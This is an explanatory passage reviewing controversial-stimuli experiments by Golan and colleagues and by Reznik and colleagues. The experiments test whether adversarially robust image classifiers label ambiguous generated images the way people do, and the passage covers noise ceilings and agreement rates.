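People and a network can respond to the same changes and still give different answers for a particular image. Ordinary photographs do not reveal these differences well because accurate classifiers mostly agree on them. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives the example of a network that learns to distinguish pets from wild animals by traces left by the camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network could agree with people almost perfectly on photographs taken in the usual way. Hearing research has a similar problem. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that standard and robust models make nearly identical predictions of brain responses to natural sounds.

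Golan and colleagues' solution was to create controversial stimuli, images to which two models confidently give different labels. Suppose that model A should see a 3 and model B a 7. The score to maximise is

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(3),\;1-p_A(7),\;p_B(7),\;1-p_B(3)\,\}$$

where $p_A(3)$ is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 3 in image x. Taking the smallest of the four numbers means that all of them have to be high. If A gives 0.9 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7, while B gives 0.8 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, the score is 0.8. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of a smoother version of this score. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75.

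Testing a model with an ordinary adversarial attack is valid only if the correct label stays the same, which may not hold if the attack changes what people see. Controversial stimuli, which are images that two models classify differently, avoid this problem because any label people give disagrees with at least one of the models.

The researchers tested nine models that classify handwritten digits and seven that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. For the digits, 30 people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could give several digits a high rating, or none. The CIFAR-10 experiment worked the same way, with 420 controversial images and 60 photographs. The researchers ran it twice, each time with new controversial images and 30 new people. They scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and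 people's ratings.

When both models were standard networks, the controversial images usually looked meaningless. When one of the pair was an ℓ2-trained robust digit network, traces of recognisable digits appeared, and people tended to see the digit that the robust network had identified. The hypothesis predicts this. But Reznik and colleagues point out that the images were often unrecognisable when both networks were robust.

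On CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues found that the two robust networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard networks did. JEM-20, a model trained both to label images correctly and to learn which images are likely to occur, did better still. Its lead came from the ordinary photographs, because on the controversial images alone it was not significantly better than the robust networks. The best model on the ordinary photographs was a standard network first trained on ImageNet, so a test with only photographs would have ranked the models differently.

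The adversarially trained networks did less well on digits. The ℓ2-trained network came fourth, and the ℓ∞-trained one was among the models that did significantly worse than the top four. The best model learned a separate description of what each digit looks like, and classified an image by finding the description that fitted best.

### The noise ceiling

None of these models predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. Researchers make this comparison using a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could get. The ceiling is below 100% because people disagree, so no single set of answers can match all of them.

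If nine out of ten people call an image a lion and the other calls it a truck, a model can agree with at most 90% of them, by answering "lion". Researchers usually estimate this maximum as a range. For the lower end, they predict each person's answer from the other people's answers. For the upper end, they include that person's own answer, which makes the prediction look slightly better than it should.

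A model that scores below the lower end has missed something that people consistently see. All of Golan and colleagues' models scored below it, including the robust ones. But many of the images showed nothing that people could recognise, and a classifier trained only to tell cats from horses has never had to decide whether an image contains an animal. Failing on such images is a difference from people, but it reveals little about where a network places the boundary between cats and horses.

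### Four robust classifiers and 1,008 images

Reznik and colleagues dealt with this problem by creating the images with BigGAN, the image generator mentioned earlier, so that they would contain something like an object. Of the four robust ImageNet classifiers they used, two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Each image came from the following procedure:

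1. Choose two of the four networks and assign each a different class, such as "lion" for one and "container ship" for the other.
2. Give BigGAN 128 random numbers, which control the details of the picture, and two more that control the mixture of the two classes.
3. Show the resulting picture to both networks and record the probability that each gives to its assigned class.
4. Generate 22 new sets of numbers, favouring those like the most successful sets so far, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.
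5. Run the whole search eight times from different starting points and keep the three images on which the networks disagree most strongly.

The search minimises

$$-\log p_1(\text{lion})-\log p_2(\text{container ship})$$

which is the same as maximising the product of the two probabilities. Two moderately confident networks, with probabilities of 0.7 each, give a product of 0.49. If one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the product is only 0.0099, so the search cannot succeed by convincing just one of them. It does not use gradients, so the results do not depend on how smooth or noisy the networks' gradients are.

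The eight classes were easy to tell apart. Four were kinds of animal, including lions and golden retrievers, and four were kinds of vehicle, including container ships and race cars. There were 1,008 images, three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ways to assign two classes. Sixty people recruited through Prolific each labelled 168 images, so every image received ten answers. Participants chose between the two assigned classes, with no time limit, and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

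Each network agreed with people about half the time on the images that targeted it: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. Guessing would give 50%. The other nine participants' answers predicted a person's answer with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy, so people were not simply guessing.

The networks did no better on the clearest images. When all ten people gave the same answer, the four networks agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of the answers that people marked as certain, while other people's answers predicted those with about 93% accuracy.

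A more sensitive measure, which gives more weight to images on which people or networks have a stronger preference, showed a weak relationship for the two convolutional networks. On its scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship, they scored 0.10 and 0.15, both significantly above zero. The scores of the two transformers did not differ significantly from zero.

People may have chosen labels by elimination, as in the recognition tests with short lists of labels, so their agreement with one another may overstate how recognisable the images were. But even if people relied on rough cues, such as a patch of blue for a ship, the networks did not use those cues in the same way.

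### What the chance result means

Each image was designed to make two networks disagree, so every answer people gave matched one network and contradicted the other. The average score over the four networks therefore had to be 50%, but each network's score did not have to be close to 50%. If one network had divided the classes as people do, people would have repeatedly agreed with it, and the networks paired against it would have scored well below 50%.

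Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. For each of the four networks, they replaced the 60 participants with simulated ones whose choices followed that network's preferences, with enough randomness to match the disagreement among real people. The network then agreed with its simulated participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of the images that targeted it. A network that categorised images as people do could therefore have scored close to the noise ceiling, but none of the four did.

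The 50% figure does not estimate how often a robust network agrees with people in general, because the search kept only the most extreme images on which at least one of the two networks had to be wrong. If two networks agreed with people on nearly all images but made different mistakes, a thorough search could find those mistakes, and each network might score about 50% on the images it found.

Reznik and colleagues also tested each network on the images that targeted the other three. They then tested 17 more robust classifiers from RobustBench, which had not been used to create or choose the images. The table compares how well the classifiers agreed with people to how well other participants did.

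| Source of the prediction | Images | Agreement with a participant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four robust networks | Those that target the network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks | Those that target only other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

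The last two rows differ because people agree with the majority more often than they agree with another individual. If nine out of ten people say "lion", nine of the ten agree with the majority of the others, but two people picked at random agree only 80% of the time.

The four networks did much better on images that targeted other networks, so many of the errors the search found were specific to one network rather than common to robust networks. This fits the results with metamers, which other networks tended to recognise only when people did. Testing a network only on images that target other networks would miss such errors.

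People might also have individual weaknesses that a targeted search could exploit, but researchers cannot run such a search on a person's brain. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 17 networks and individual participants, because the images were not designed to fool either. The networks agreed with a given participant 14 percentage points less often than other participants did. If one of these networks were added to the group of participants unlabeled, its answers would usually stand out.

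The 17 networks also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. This suggests that robust networks do not all share one non-human way of categorising these images. However, the images came from a search for disagreement between robust networks, which probably lowered the 67.2% figure.

Agreement with people was not significantly related to a network's robustness, its accuracy on ordinary photographs or its size. Robustness, measured as accuracy under AutoAttack, ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% among the 17 networks. A comparison of so few networks could have missed a weak relationship.

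The study included no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training improves agreement with people. The training may have raised agreement from a much lower level. Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that it does improve agreement, but they come from small photographs and only two robust networks. Reznik and colleagues also tested only one version of each network, so they could not tell whether another network with the same design and training would have made the same errors.

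### How both sets of results can be true

Robust networks look close to human vision in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, but far from it in those of Reznik and colleagues. These results are compatible because the experiments sample different images. Suppose again that a single measurement separates cats, at 0, from dogs, at 10. People now switch from "cat" to "dog" at 5, while one robust network switches at 2 and another at 8. Neither network changes its answer when a training image is shifted by up to 1.

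If either network is used to change a picture of a cat far enough towards "dog", people will eventually see a dog too. People switch at 5, so they need a larger change than the network that switches at 2, much as Gaziv and colleagues found. A search for images on which the two networks disagree can find only those between 2 and 8. People agree with the network that switches at 8 on images from 2 to 5, and with the other network on images from 5 to 8. Each network therefore agrees with people on half of this range, even though people are completely consistent and both networks respond to the same measurement as people.

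In this example, the networks use the same feature as people and differ only in where they place the boundary between classes. Real networks may also use different features or combine them differently, and agreement rates alone cannot show which of these differences is present. The training goal cannot show this either, because it does not specify how a network should respond to changes outside the perturbation budget.

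The choice of networks may also explain part of the contrast. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained with an ℓ2 limit, and found that networks trained with an ℓ∞ limit were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen class. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained for robustness under an ℓ∞ limit. Repeating their experiment with ℓ2-trained and standard networks would show how much of the disagreement depends on the norm and how much adversarial training reduces it.
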